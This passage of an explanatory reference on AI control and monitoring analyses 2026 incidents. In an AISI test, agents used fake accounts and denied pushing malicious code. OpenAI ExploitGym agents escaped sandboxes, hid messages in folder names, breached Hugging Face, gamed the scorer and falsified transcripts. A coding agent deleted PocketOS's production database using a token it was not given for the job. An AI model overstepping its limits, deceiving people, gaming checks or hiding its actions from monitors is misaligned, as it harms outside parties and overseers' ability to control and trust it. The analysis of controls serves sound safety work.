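Monitoring for concealment works much better when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and final outputs "far underperforms" monitoring the reasoning, and that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitoring the reasoning worked fairly well, but not perfectly, for most leading models.

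In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter asked how OpenAI tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. One reply was that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and the monitor would probably detect that thinking. That was a fair answer in the spring of 2026, but AISI's December findings on newer models have weakened it.

### AISI's test with an open internet connection

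In late July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst run alone included seven, according to Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. In that run, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press for approval of malicious code in a public software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then swapped in a new version of the harmful part while claiming to have corrected an accident. One agent also left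 public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. They were authorised to do only that, but their access went much further, because no network rule distinguished downloading a tool from writing to a stranger. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

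The missing controls were a narrower connection, an explicit instruction, and monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The developers' usual cyber safeguards were also deliberately turned off. The models' training was in place but failed unevenly. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. All the models had the same open connection, so their dispositions evidently mattered, although some of the five that stayed in scope may have just been less capable.

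General security monitoring caught the unsanctioned activity, but took up to three days to do so. The activity began on 25 July, and the alarm came on the morning of 28 July, when the system detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour.

By then other people had limited the damage. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

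This case fits the overreach row of the table quite well. A connection that allowed only downloads from approved sites would have blocked the fake accounts and the messages to strangers, whatever the agent's reasons. The sandbox held, but that is little evidence of its strength because no agent tried to break out, and none needed to with the internet open.

Faulty instructions also contributed to the misbehaviour. Schneier explains that AISI sometimes gave agents on the harder network the instructions for the easier one, which made the task look impossible. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the instructions would have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

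### The break-in at Hugging Face

Impossible tasks played a larger part in the other incident that month. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal store, and they used it to contact each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

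OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that staff had several chances to stop this:

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on doing both |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
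| 5 July | The store had crashed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July found the link to Hugging Face |

The break-in happened between the last two rows of the table. On 8 July agents started a new message board in the rebuilt store by hiding messages in folder names, and they again found a way onto the internet. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of its machines.

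The barriers were in place but failed. OpenAI had cut off direct internet access, but every sandbox depended on one shared store that could reach the internet. The repair in early July closed the known routes through the store, but the agents found others. Two other controls were missing. OpenAI had mainly used reasoning monitors on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests like this one, and nobody was clearly responsible for halting a run after a worrying alert. In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't realise that agents were communicating, although a team had seen it in May.

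OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is retrospective, and OpenAI has improved its reviews since the breach, knowing what happened. The extra day would not have helped if staff had treated the alert like the one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

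Hugging Face did most to limit the damage by shutting the agents out on 13 July. Luck also helped, because many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Nobody has established why. OpenAI's shutdown, a week after Hugging Face's, ended a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* helps explain why the victim was better placed to act than the agents' owner. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can control the whole system. Once agents cross into other organisations, those organisations increasingly hold the available controls. OpenAI's agents had crossed into another organisation without permission, and so had AISI's when they wrote to the software project's maintainers.

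### How the agents coordinated and what they falsified

Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' conduct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved.

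The agents had already worked out how to calculate the answers needed to pass. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see whether they had found those answers honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

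Coordination let the agents do things that no single agent could. An agent stops when it submits its work, so it can't see how the scorer treats that work. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered to submit with a hidden program that would report back to the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to do so. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None alerted a human, and the researchers found at most six that considered it.

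The agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts by making them show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the researchers examined, contain falsified tool calls. All the cases found were small trials, such as a command that should have printed one word and appeared to print another. The agents also tried to rewrite earlier entries, but the researchers saw no attempt succeed. In nearly every case, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, and only rarely about fooling people.

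OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may describe different records. Even on the researchers' account, an agent had to set up the false outputs in steps that its transcript showed, so a careful reader could have noticed. But a search is most likely to miss skilful falsification. The researchers also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

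This incident is the best evidence so far for the table's last two rows, and it changes the one on coordination. According to the table, monitoring detects coordination only if somebody compares sessions, but a team noticed it in May without any special system. The difficulty was getting anyone to act. The requirement that agents share nothing they can write to is also very hard to meet, since folder names were enough to carry messages. On concealment, the incident gives some direct support for keeping records out of agents' reach. Agents edited the log files they could find, but this did not affect the transcripts, which another system recorded.

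OpenAI's later experiments also support what the table shows about instructions. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

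The third case involved a single agent doing an ordinary programming job, with no attack. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

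When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause. If this account is right, the case combines overreach with destructive error, because the agent used the token without having been given it for this job and was wrong about what the command would destroy.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had created this one to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to choose. The other missing control was a delay. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to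 change their mind, but a deletion sent by a program, like this one, took effect immediately.

Written rules did not stop the agent from deleting the storage volume. Its instructions prohibited guessing, and also prohibited running destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so it violated the intent of the second rule but not its wording. The backups didn't help either, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data and the deletion made them unavailable too.

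Crane was contacting Railway's managers within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent that day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports.

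Recovery, which has no column in the table, limited the damage here. It neither prevents nor detects misbehaviour, but it can make the consequences much less serious. Railway has since made recovery much easier, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions sent by programs now also wait 48 hours. If that delay had existed a week earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion, since he needed only ten minutes.

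### A simple model of the remaining loss

The following formula is this reference's own illustration. It comes from none of the studies, and the figures in the example are invented. It shows how a limit and a monitor combine:

remaining loss = *pL*[1 − *c*(1 − *f*)][1 − *rs*]

Here *p* is how often a kind of misbehaviour occurs in a year, and *L* is the loss from each case if nothing stops it. The limit covers a share *c* of cases and fails in a share *f* of those, so it blocks *c*(1 − *f*) of all cases. The monitor's recall, *r*, is the share of the remaining cases that it catches. Someone who acts on an alert can still prevent a share *s* of the loss.

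Suppose the invoice agent does something harmful twice a year, at a cost of £200,000 each time. In one version, it deletes the supplier database in seconds. In another, it leaks salaries a few lines at a time in emails it is allowed to send. A limit on deletion is easy to write, so it covers 90% of cases, but a limit on leaks covers only 20% because software can't easily tell a harmful email from a harmless one.

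| | Instant deletion | Deletion with a 48-hour delay | Slow leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit covers (*c*) | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Limit fails (*f*) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Monitor catches (*r*) | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Loss still preventable (*s*) | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| **Yearly loss with neither control** | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| **With the limit only** | £58,000 | £58,000 | £324,000 |
| **With the monitor only** | £392,800 | £76,000 | £176,000 |
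| **With both** | £56,956 | £11,020 | £142,560 |

For the instant deletion, an excellent monitor saves almost nothing, because only 2% of the loss is left to prevent by the time it raises an alert. Raising its recall from 90% to 100% would save about £100 a year on top of the limit. With the 48-hour delay and the limit in place, the same monitor saves about £47,000 a year instead of about £1,000. For the slow leak, most of the savings come from the monitor and only a little from the limit.

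Instructions and training affect *p*. If better instructions halved the number of attempts, every figure in the table would halve too. Giving the agent an impossible task raises *p*.

The formula assumes that someone acts on every alert. If staff respond to only half of them, the loss in the middle column rises from £11,020 to £34,510. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, an investigation and a correct diagnosis, but no one stopped the run, so the monitor contributed nothing in that case.

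The formula also assumes that the monitor works as well on cases that get past the limit as on others. This is often false, because whatever defeats the limit may defeat the monitor too. For example, an agent that gains administrator control can leave its sandbox and edit the log of how it did so. In the middle column, 10% of cases get past because the limit never covered them and 4.5% because the limit failed. If the monitor misses all of the second group, the yearly loss is £25,600, more than twice what the formula predicts. If it misses both groups, the loss is £58,000, and the company pays for a monitor that prevents none of it.

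In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI now wants each security goal to have several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once.

Failures can also spread from one agent to another. When one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them on the board for the rest. If agents share what they find, a flaw that only one in a thousand can find becomes available to all of them. The formula misses this because it treats each case as separate, as if a limit with a 5% failure rate would hold against 95 agents in 100.

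Some researchers would object to this kind of calculation. Barrett and colleagues cite work arguing that the usual methods based on failure probabilities can't describe how people lose control of complex systems that include AI. They instead look for places where the control loop could break. The objection is fair if anyone reads the table's figures in pounds as a forecast, since nobody knows *p* or *f* for a new model. The formula is more useful for finding which number matters most, which in the deletion case was the time left to act.

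A company can also test how often its controls fail together instead of assuming they won't. The invoice company could run its agent on a copy of its systems with the £5,000 ceiling switched off, plant invoices that could lead the agent to overpay, and count how many of the resulting payments its monitor flags. It could then repeat the trial with an agent that has permission to edit the log.
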